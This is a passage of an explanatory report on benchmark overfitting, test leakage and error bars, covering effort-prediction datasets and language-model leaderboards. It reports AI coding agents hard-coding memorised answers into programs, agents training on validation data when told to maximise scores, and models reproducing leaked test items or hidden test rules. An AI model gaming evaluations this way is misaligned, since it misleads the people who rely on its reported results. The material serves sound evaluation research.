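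With M possible messages and n test cases, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every one of these models has a score within

√( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. For ten yes/no answers and a probability of 95%, this is 2.3 points with 10,000 cases and 16 points with 200.

The Amazon researchers measured messages in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If the vocabulary has V tokens and a message has at most B of them, M is at most V^(B+1), and the bound becomes

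√( ((B + 1) × ln V + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 20,000 test cases, 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula allows an error of 9.5 points, far more than anyone observed. The researchers acknowledge that the formula is loose, because it counts every possible token string, and most are nonsense.

The bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for effort data, but the argument helps explain why some searches are riskier than others. It takes only a few yes/no answers to describe the number of neighbours in an analogy method and the attributes it uses. Kirsopp and Shepperd's search chooses which past projects to keep, and describing that choice takes one answer per project. The description then grows as fast as the dataset, so the bound never falls below 59% of the range of possible errors, however many projects there are.

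### Research agents with limited feedback

The Amazon researchers could test their explanation directly because an AI agent, unlike a person, can start afresh with no memory of a test set. They used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus and eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. For each task, an "explorer" agent ran up to several hundred experiments and saw its score on a validation set after each. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases. A second agent summarised the explorer's strategy in 32 or 64 tokens. A third built a model using only that summary and the training data.

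The explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on a holdout set that no agent saw. In 38 of the 41 cases where the explorer set a new record, the third agent came within 5% of the explorer's score using a 32-token summary. With a blank summary, the third agent only did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did convey the improvements. In the language-modelling task, the explorer had changed about 30 settings from their defaults. A 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its result, but an 8-token summary was not.

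However, a 5% margin allows a model with 94% accuracy to fall by 4.7 points, so this comparison would miss inflation of the size that the Delft researchers found. The comparison with the holdout set is more sensitive.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten its previous best. This is a one-bit version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. On all eight tasks, this explorer did at least as well on the holdout set as one that saw full scores, so the agents seem to have needed little of the detail in the scores. On the five classification tasks, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

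The same counting argument bounds the error here. With 50 submissions and a limit of seven records, the agent can reach its seventh record through about 14 million different feedback histories. This guarantees an error of at most 4.7 points with 5,000 validation cases, or at most 24 points with 200.

The Amazon researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation cases with their answers, told them to maximise the validation score at all costs and, for five of the tasks, used smaller validation sets, down to 200 pictures for CIFAR-10. The agents trained on the validation cases. On 38 of 102 occasions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Given a 128-token summary, the third agent fell more than 5% short of all 38 of these validation results and of 6 of the other 64.

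Like the agents in the experiment, researchers who study software effort prediction can see the answers. But whenever the validation set was small, the agents had both visible answers and aggressive instructions, so the experiment can't show how far an agent would overfit to 200 cases if it saw only its scores.

The experiment also can't detect overfitting that happened before it began. For CIFAR-10, the validation and holdout sets are two halves of the public test set. If years of research had fitted network designs to those 10,000 images, both halves would overstate the designs' accuracy equally. The agents probably know the designs from their training data, so a summary can specify one in a few tokens. The Amazon researchers recognise that the agents may also have memorised validation cases in training, and suggest using datasets collected after the training ended.

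### Feedback on several criteria

Publishing only new records protects a test set less well when users care about different things, as Allouah and Duchi showed. Suppose three models arrive in this order:

| Model | Coding error | Translation error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If only the average counts, the third model does not set a record, and its developer learns little. But it is the best model so far for anyone who needs only translation, so a leaderboard that serves those users has to reveal its score.

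Allouah and Duchi define *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest series of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, frontier capacity is 11, because the error can fall by 10 points at most ten times. When users may weight the criteria freely, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With enough criteria, the test size needed for k submissions can therefore grow with √k instead of log k. This holds even if the leaderboard shows only which model is best, without scores.

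Frontier capacity grows much more slowly if users may rank models by only one criterion at a time. Keung and two colleagues used seven measures of error for effort prediction. If each measure ran from 0 to 100, using seven would raise frontier capacity from 11 to at most 71.

The table shows the results of their attacks on four language-model benchmarks. In each attack, only the last submission, which combined earlier random rules, depended on feedback. The gap is again the 90th percentile of the difference between the best scores on the reused and held-out questions.

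| Benchmark | Reused questions | Random rules that got feedback: overall score only | Random rules that got feedback: all criteria | Gap: overall score only | Gap: all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 204 | 2 | 529 | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 2 | 1,018 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Open LLM | 1,278 | 2 | 1,787 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | almost none | 12,964 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

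On HELM Lite, random rules almost never beat the best existing model overall. The attacker learned nothing from the overall-score leaderboard and took an undeserved first place in only 1% of trials. With feedback on all ten criteria, that share rose to 99%.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance rather than the attack. LiveBench had 204 reused and 408 held-out questions. If a model answers 60% of all the questions correctly, its scores on the two sets would differ by about 7 points or more in a tenth of random splits. The 7.2-point gap could be mostly chance, so the extra 3.3 points with detailed feedback are better evidence of overfitting.

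### Agents on a small dataset

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 experiments by language-model agents, more than a research group could run by hand. But an agent may not need many trials to overfit a small dataset. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 258 recordings of people reciting the Quran, already transcribed by speech-recognition software. The agents had to write a program to identify the verses in each transcript and where each one began. They could run up to 30 experiments in an hour and saw their results on all 258 recordings. The score was a sum of error rates, where 0 is perfect and a program that recognises nothing gets 2.

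Each agent made three attempts. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, ran 16 to 30 experiments and reached a better score of 0.007. Much of that advantage came from memorised answers. Codex's programs had between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none.

In a second study, the researchers added a held-out test set and told the agents about it. They also stopped showing the expected answers when a program failed, and kept the agents from seeing other attempts. The agents stopped memorising, but Codex still did better at finding and separating verses in the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. It therefore had a good general method that its memorised answers had hidden. Because the researchers made all the changes at once,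 their results don't show which one stopped the memorising.

Agents can also look overfitted when the real problem is a noisy evaluation. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that enter past Kaggle contests. Earlier research had found that if such agents picked their final entry by test score instead of validation score, the share of their attempts that win medals would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be luck, because the entry was picked and judged by the same test score.

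Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data split for the whole search, hid the answers, had a separate program do the scoring, and used a tenth of the labelled data only for the final choice. Their agents then kept improving, from an average percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. The researchers conclude that coding errors and changing splits, not memorised data, had caused the apparent overfitting.

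The choice of model may matter too. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), agents refine investment signals on data from one period and are then tested on data from a later one. The leading models lost less in the later period than the others, and they also tried more varied ideas.

### Many groups and thousands of trials on 60 to 200 cases

The Delft results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that choosing among 30 settings inflates a score by half to one standard error. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is about 1.5 to 3 percentage points on 200 cases and 2.5 to 5 on 60. On Desharnais, where the standard error is about 13% of the average error, a tuned method would look roughly 6.5% to 13% better than it is. This estimate extrapolates from classification tasks with far more cases, but its upper figure is close to the 14% calculated earlier for the best of 20 equally good methods. Schneider and colleagues'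 estimates for 100 cases suggest that longer searches with flexible methods can inflate scores more.

More groups would add little inflation if they all worked separately. Fifty groups that each try 30 settings make 1,500 trials. Even if all the trials were independent and equally good, luck would raise the best score by only about 3.4 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for a single group. The greater danger is that groups learn from one another's scores, and none of these experiments tested that. The Delft researchers drew new data for every run and say that their results don't capture the inflation that builds up across a community. The Amazon researchers' explorers didn't build on one another's work either.

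An agent that runs thousands of trials and combines the results could make a small test set useless. With 2,000 random answer sheets instead of 100, the majority-vote attack described earlier would get about 99% of the 200 yes/no questions right, using only the scores. The agents in these experiments did nothing like this when they saw only scores. The Ladder would block most of the attack, but only where someone can keep the answers hidden, so it can't protect Desharnais and COCOMO 81, whose answers have been public for decades.

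However, agents could play the authors in the simulation proposed earlier, where a long series of authors tries to improve on the best method for the same 77 artificial projects. Comparing the results with those of a second series of agents, each given a fresh set of 77 projects, would show how much of the inflation came from sharing the data.

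## Audits of public language-model benchmarks

A model's benchmark score can be too high even if nobody tuned the model on the benchmark. Its training data may have included the questions and answers, or its developer may have tested many versions and published only the best score. Since 2025, several outside groups have looked for signs of both.

The answers in effort datasets were always public, but a conventional effort model, such as a regression, fitted to 76 Desharnais projects contains no information about the 77th, even if the researcher remembers it. A language model, however, may have learned the answers in training.

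### Test questions that models recite

The November 2026 audit *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for leaked questions from 20 benchmarks in four *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, not yet to follow instructions. The models came from the Chinese companies Baidu (ERNIE-5.5-Flash), DeepSeek (V4-Flash), Tencent (Hy3-preview) and Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.5). The benchmarks covered common sense, reading, mathematics, programming and science. For each test question, the researchers:

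1. gave the model a few solved examples, followed by the question;
2. turned off the signals that normally end its output, so that it kept writing after its answer;
3. compared the extra text with the other questions in the same test set, ignoring any that were in the prompt;
4. counted a question as leaked if the model had written out the whole question, all its answer options and the correct answer.

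They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but didn't accept paraphrases. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. The table shows the share of leaked questions in five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 164 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
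| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 448 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 14,042 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |

After answering one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE wrote out the next 15 in the order of the test file, and 14 matched exactly. ERNIE and MiMo also reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original misspelling, "examble". These results are hard to explain unless the test files were in the training data. The developers may not have put them there on purpose, since a large collection of web text could easily include them.

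The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, giving no credit for leaked questions but still counting them in the total.

| Model | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked questions | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 85.2 | 68.6 | 1 | 4 |
| MiMo | 80.0 | 75.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Hy3 | 79.9 | 78.6 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | 4 | 2 |

### What the recitation test can miss

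A model may have seen a question without reciting it, so finding no matches doesn't prove that its training data were clean. The chance of a match also depends on how much the model writes. The output limit was 4,096 tokens on GPQA but only 256 on MMLU, which left little room for further questions. The leak rates of different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

The matching rule matters even more on some benchmarks. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. Under the strict rule, 6.1% of HumanEval+ counted as leaked from ERNIE. When only the question had to match, the figure was 98.8%, and ERNIE's adjusted score fell from 78.7 to 1.2. The order of the four overall averages stayed the same under every rule the researchers tried.

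The method can also flag leaks where there are none. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence can often predict the other, so the method flagged 12% to 15% of the test as leaked for each of the four models. The researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but still gave the models no credit for them in the averages. WinoGrande accounts for more than a third of the small drops for DeepSeek and Hy3.

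### Hidden rules and control groups

Models that act as agents can also reveal leaks by following rules that nobody gave them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses hidden tests to decide whether an agent has completed a task. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the older Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when K3.1 Pro was asked to list its instructions, it included such rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for K3.

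In one task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro gave the exact ranges that the hidden test would check for each of the four voices. A model could partly guess these, because music textbooks give standard ranges. An earlier report on the model had stronger evidence, because the model kept applying a hidden rule even after researchers edited the task to contradict it. Another language model did the counting in the 2026 audit, so the exact numbers are less certain than the word-for-word matches in base models.

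Leakage seems to vary greatly between benchmarks. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) covered 83 software-engineering benchmarks and found average leak rates of 2.8% for those in Java and 0.7% for those in C or C++. But one Java benchmark, BigCloneBench, had a rate of 55.7%, so a low average doesn't show that a particular benchmark has little leakage.

A high rate can also be normal for the type of question. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined tasks in which a model reads a report of a software problem and finds the file that needs changing. The text named a correct file in 63 of 199 benchmark reports (31.7%) and in 57 of 199 similar reports from outside the benchmark (28.6%). People who report bugs often name the file, so these clues aren't evidence that this benchmark in particular had leaked, though they can make the task easier.

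### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into a score for each language model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. There is no fixed set of questions to leak, and new visitors bring new ones, so memorising old questions should help less.

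Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several anonymous versions of a model, saw the scores privately and published only the best. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions in the Arena and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. The researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

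They also submitted models to test the effect of private testing. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies can only be due to chance, and its size is not unusual given that each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If these margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points above its true score on average. That could raise a model several places on this leaderboard.

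Their simulation suggested a larger effect, but the paper's figures for it differ. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures include real differences between versions as well as luck, because the simulated versions were not equally good.

LMArena objected to this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. In its simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, which it argued would disappear as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

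The operators are right that choosing a better model doesn't inflate its score. Their figure of 11 points is compatible with the 20 points above, because luck matters less with more votes and the two identical copies probably had fewer than 3,000 votes. But if new votes are added to the old ones, they remove the bias only gradually. A model with 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 new ones would still have about half its original advantage.

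New votes also can't correct for a model designed to please the voters. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's operators as saying that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard had been customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the public version separately. The customised model may well have deserved its score, but it was a poor guide to the performance of the model people could download.

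Singh and colleagues argued that access to the Arena's data makes this kind of specialisation easier. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the Arena itself.

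The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy for preferred companies. LMArena says it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit several versions. It adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The published rules may still have favoured providers who knew how much testing was allowed, and LMArena promised to state that amount explicitly.

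Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions of a model privately. If a company releases a model it tested privately, the model's score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies still receive private results without having to publish them all, which was the first thing Singh and colleagues wanted to change.

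Software effort researchers can be just as selective, but they can't collect new votes. If a method scores well on the Desharnais projects by luck, it will get the same score every time someone repeats the test.

### Small leads on fixed benchmarks

Many of the best-known language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. The standard errors in the table are again for a model with a true accuracy of 80%. The sizes come from the November 2026 audit, except for SWE-bench Verified and Arena-Hard, whose sizes come from OpenAI and LMArena.

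| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 164 | 3.1 |
| MBPP+ (short Python programs) | 378 | 2.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 448 | 1.9 |
| OpenBookQA, MATH-500, MBPP, SWE-bench Verified, Arena-Hard | 500 each | 1.8 |

HumanEval is barely larger than the Kitchenham effort dataset, and MBPP+ is smaller than China.

Even if every developer publishes every score, luck has probably raised the leader's score on such a benchmark. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated by how much. They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to account for the full benchmark's larger size.

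On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, two of 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the top score. Luck would have added far more if all 173 models were equally good and their luck independent, but 0.9 points still matters for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 increases in the record in 2025 were smaller than that. Thirteen models were too close to the top to separate reliably.

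Across 14 benchmarks, luck added an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points to the leader's score. In a check that ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, correcting for this luck reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

This method can only use the scores that developers published. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead asked how many unpublished versions a developer could have tried before a model's lead was no longer convincing. That number depends on how similar the versions are. Under a range of plausible assumptions, trying 27 related versions requires the same safety margin as trying 5 to 19 independent ones.

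They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead wasn't statistically significant even before allowing for hidden versions. The top model led by 2.6 standard errors. If the scores of the hidden versions had a correlation of at least 0.56, this lead would remain significant with at most 17 of them, or at most eight after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates.

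Nobody outside the company knows the real number or correlation, so the calculation tests how fragile the claim is and is not evidence that the company did anything wrong. It accounts for selection bias but not adaptive overfitting.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI helped select the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to replace an older set with many faulty tasks. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions slowing progress, faulty tests and leaked solutions. These are easy to confuse because they can all affect the same scores.

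Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. A benchmark becomes *saturated* when the best models score so close to its practical limit that it no longer separates them. That limit can be well below 100% if some tasks are impossible.

OpenAI looked for faulty tasks among 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description had left out.

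If nobody could solve those 82 tasks and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a model with 81% would have little left to gain. This limit is rough, because some of the 82 may be solvable and some of the other 362 may be faulty. Faulty tests like these make models look worse than they are, while leakage makes them look better.

OpenAI's evidence of leakage came from having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get each model to reveal details of a task. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some tasks. GPT-5 had been given the official solution and could have revealed parts of it to the models, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks had leaked.

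Faulty tests also make leaked information more valuable. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes and inferred that it might appear in the hidden tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A capable engineer without leaked information could have failed all of them. If leaked information accounts for all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to the model's score.

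OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its search had found fewer and milder leaks, and called for more benchmarks with privately written questions. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, because it sells models that compete on them. But the faulty tests are a good reason to drop the older benchmark even without the evidence of leakage.

Nobody seems to have retired an effort dataset in this way, despite the faulty records and public answers. Saturation isn't a problem for these datasets, since no method predicts effort almost perfectly.

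### Accuracy on questions that did not leak

A model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised, so giving no credit for leaked questions can greatly understate its ability. It is fairer to compare its accuracy on the leaked questions with its accuracy on the rest. The figures in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* are detailed enough to estimate both accuracies for ERNIE.

| Benchmark | ERNIE, leaked questions | ERNIE, other questions | The other three models, all questions |
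|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 88% to 96% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 87% | 72% to 85% |
| MMLU | 92% | 87% | 81% to 85% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% | 48% to 51% |

ERNIE did no better than its rivals on the GPQA questions that it hadn't recited. If its real accuracy is 50%, leakage added about 9 points to its published score of 59%. On OpenBookQA, however, it did almost as well on the other questions as on the leaked ones.

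Across all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE averages about 84 on the questions it didn't recite. That would keep it in first place, about four points ahead of the next model. ERNIE can therefore rank first or last in the same audit, depending on whether one leaves out the leaked questions or counts them as wrong.

Neither average is a reliable measure of ERNIE's ability. Counting leaked questions as wrong assumes it couldn't have solved any of them. Leaving them out assumes it wasn't trained on the others, which is unlikely for a model that can reproduce most of a test set. The questions it reproduced may also be easier. Scoring the other three models separately on the same two groups of questions would help check this.

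The comparison fails completely on HumanEval, where ERNIE reproduced all but six of the 164 problems. It solved those six, but they are too few to show how well it can program. Measuring that would require new problems, like those Zhang and colleagues commissioned to check GSM8K scores.

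## How to test on a small shared dataset and report the result

Effort researchers mostly have to keep using the projects they have, whereas a developer can replace HumanEval with new programming problems. Researchers can't undo decades of reuse, but they can avoid the faults that inflated earlier results and report how much of a new result could be luck. The steps below apply to a single study of effort prediction, and most also work for a small AI benchmark.

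| Step | Cause of inflation it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State which projects or questions the result is meant for | distribution shift | a narrower claim |
| Include a guessing or median baseline | missing comparison | almost none |
| Choose the accuracy measure beforehand | faulty measure, selection bias | no switching to a more flattering one |
| Keep all preprocessing and tuning inside the training part | scoring on training data, selection bias | computing time |
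| Split by time where cases have dates | learning from later cases | fewer test cases |
| Compare methods on the same cases, with an interval that allows for dependence | mistaking luck for an improvement | few clear winners |
| Report how many variants were tried | selection bias | record-keeping, less impressive results |
| Confirm once on data never used before | adaptive overfitting, and most of the above | collecting new data |

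None of these steps catches a bug in the code, so authors should also publish their code and their prediction for every case to let others recalculate the scores.

### Population, baseline and measure

A paper that uses Desharnais can report how well a method predicted effort on projects that ten Canadian organisations finished between 1983 and 1988. Any broader claim is an extrapolation, and the authors should say so.

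*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error, because it includes the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Effort researchers want to predict effort for projects other than the 77 in the Desharnais dataset, so they need the larger margin. Even that is probably too small, because calculating it this way means assuming that the 77 projects are a random sample.

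Random guessing is the easiest baseline to beat, and the median effort of past projects is usually harder. A new effort prediction method should also beat a regression on the logarithm of project size, since simple regressions have matched or beaten much more complex methods.

The choice of tasks, like the choice of measure, can decide which model comes first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) averaged the scores of about 55 language models over every possible set of four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first. An author who picked the tasks after seeing the scores could make any of those six the winner.

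For effort data, the mean absolute residual (MAR) or an error on the logarithmic scale is a reasonable main measure, while MMRE is not. The best choice also depends on who will use the estimates. Shepperd and MacDonell point out that some users want to minimise total error and others are more averse to risk.

Authors can make the choice credible through *preregistration*, which means writing down the plan before collecting results. This is best practice according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. Preregistration offers less protection on an old shared dataset such as Desharnais, because anyone who has read the literature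 on it already knows which methods and measures have done well.

### Tuning and splitting

For a dated dataset of 77 projects, the tuning and time-order steps fit together like this:

1. Sort the projects by completion date and put the first 20 on file.
2. Using only the projects on file, choose the attributes, rescale them, and tune the settings by leave-one-out.
3. Predict the next project, record the error, and add the project to the file.
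4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no projects are left.

This gives 57 test errors instead of 77, which makes the standard error of the average about 16% larger. With 30 settings to choose from, tuning takes about 82,000 model fits, which is feasible for regression or analogy. Desharnais records only the year of completion, so a stricter version would predict each year's projects from those of earlier years. If a dataset has no dates, the authors can use nested cross-validation and warn that the result may be optimistic, since leave-one-out was too optimistic on both datasets that Sigweni and colleagues tested.

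Evaluators of language models rarely train the model, but they do tune the prompt and other settings. The International Network says that tuning on the data used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for a single final test.

On a 200-question benchmark, those percentages leave only 40 to 60 questions for the final test. With 50 questions and an accuracy of 72%, the standard error is 6.3 points, twice as large as with all 200. According to the guidance, the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions matters more. With so few questions, tuning on a different benchmark and keeping all 200 for the final test would usually be better.

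### Error bars on small benchmarks

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The standard error has to allow for related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so the questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones would. When Miller treated the questions about each passage as a cluster, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same idea to planning an evaluation, using earlier results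 to decide how many sources it needs. Projects from one company in an effort dataset may be related in the same way, because the company's teams share habits and ways of recording hours.

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are unreliable when there are few questions. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, both these intervals and bootstrap intervals did worse.

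One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For an observed accuracy p on n questions, with z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The formula shifts the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. The table compares the two intervals on a 30-question test, the size of one year of AIME.

| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
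|---|---|---|
| 21 of 30 | 53.6% to 86.4% | 52.1% to 83.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

The normal approximation is worst for a perfect score, where it implies that the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It gives nearly the same range here (88.8% to 99.9% for the perfect score). They extend it to clustered questions and to comparisons between two models.

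They deliberately don't name a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe. It fails most seriously when the score is near 0% or 100%. For 148 correct answers out of 200, it gives an interval of 67.9% to 80.1%, and the Wilson interval is 67.5% to 79.6%, so the choice hardly matters in the example that follows.

### Two systems on 200 questions

Suppose two systems answer the same 200 questions. System A gets 148 right (74%) and system B gets 140 right (70%). The question-by-question results, which are invented, look like this:

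| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 124 | 24 |
| A wrong | 16 | 36 |

If the developers publish only the totals, a reader has to treat the two scores as independent. Their standard errors are 3.1 and 3.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −4.8 to 12.8 points.

A paired comparison is more precise. Each question scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. The average score is (24 − 16)/200, which is A's 4-point lead. The variance of the scores is (24 + 16)/200 − 0.04², or about 0.198, so the standard error is √(0.198/200), or about 3.15 points. The interval narrows to between −2.2 and 10.2 points but still includes zero.

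An exact test, which doesn't need the normal approximation, leads to the same conclusion. If the systems were equally good, each of the 40 disagreements would be like a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would happen about 27% of the time.

You can't tell from the totals alone how strong the evidence is. If the systems had disagreed on only 12 questions, with A right on ten of them, the scores would still be 74% and 70%. But the interval would be 0.6 to 7.4 points, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only 4% of the time. Miller therefore recommends publishing paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. In the main example, the correlation is about 0.5.

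Now suppose A is the best of ten variants that its developers tried on these 200 questions. If all ten were equally good, the top score would on average be 1.5 points too high with a correlation of 0.9 between the variants' scores, and 3.4 points too high with a correlation of 0.5, so luck could easily explain most of A's lead.

A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate of 5% by ten, which gives A's lead a 99.5% interval. This is valid if the developers fixed all ten variants in advance. If they designed each variant after learning whether the previous one had set a record, the nine yes-or-no results before the tenth could have led to any of 512 possible tenth variants. Across all ten rounds there are 1,023 possible variants, and a safe interval has to allow for all of them.

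| Interval for A's lead | Points |
|---|---|
| From the totals alone | −4.8 to 12.8 |
| Paired | −2.2 to 10.2 |
| Paired, ten variants fixed in advance | −4.9 to 12.9 |
| Paired, ten variants based on earlier results | −8.8 to 16.8 |

Both corrections are cautious because they don't account for the similarity between variants. A fair report might read: "A scored 4 points higher than B on 200 questions (paired 95% interval −2.2 to 10.2). A was the best of ten variants tried on these questions, and the interval is not adjusted for that selection."

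### How many questions would settle it

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference of δ. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, and one answer per question, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / δ²

With a variance of 0.198 and a difference of 0.04, n is about 970.

| Aim | Questions |
|---|---|
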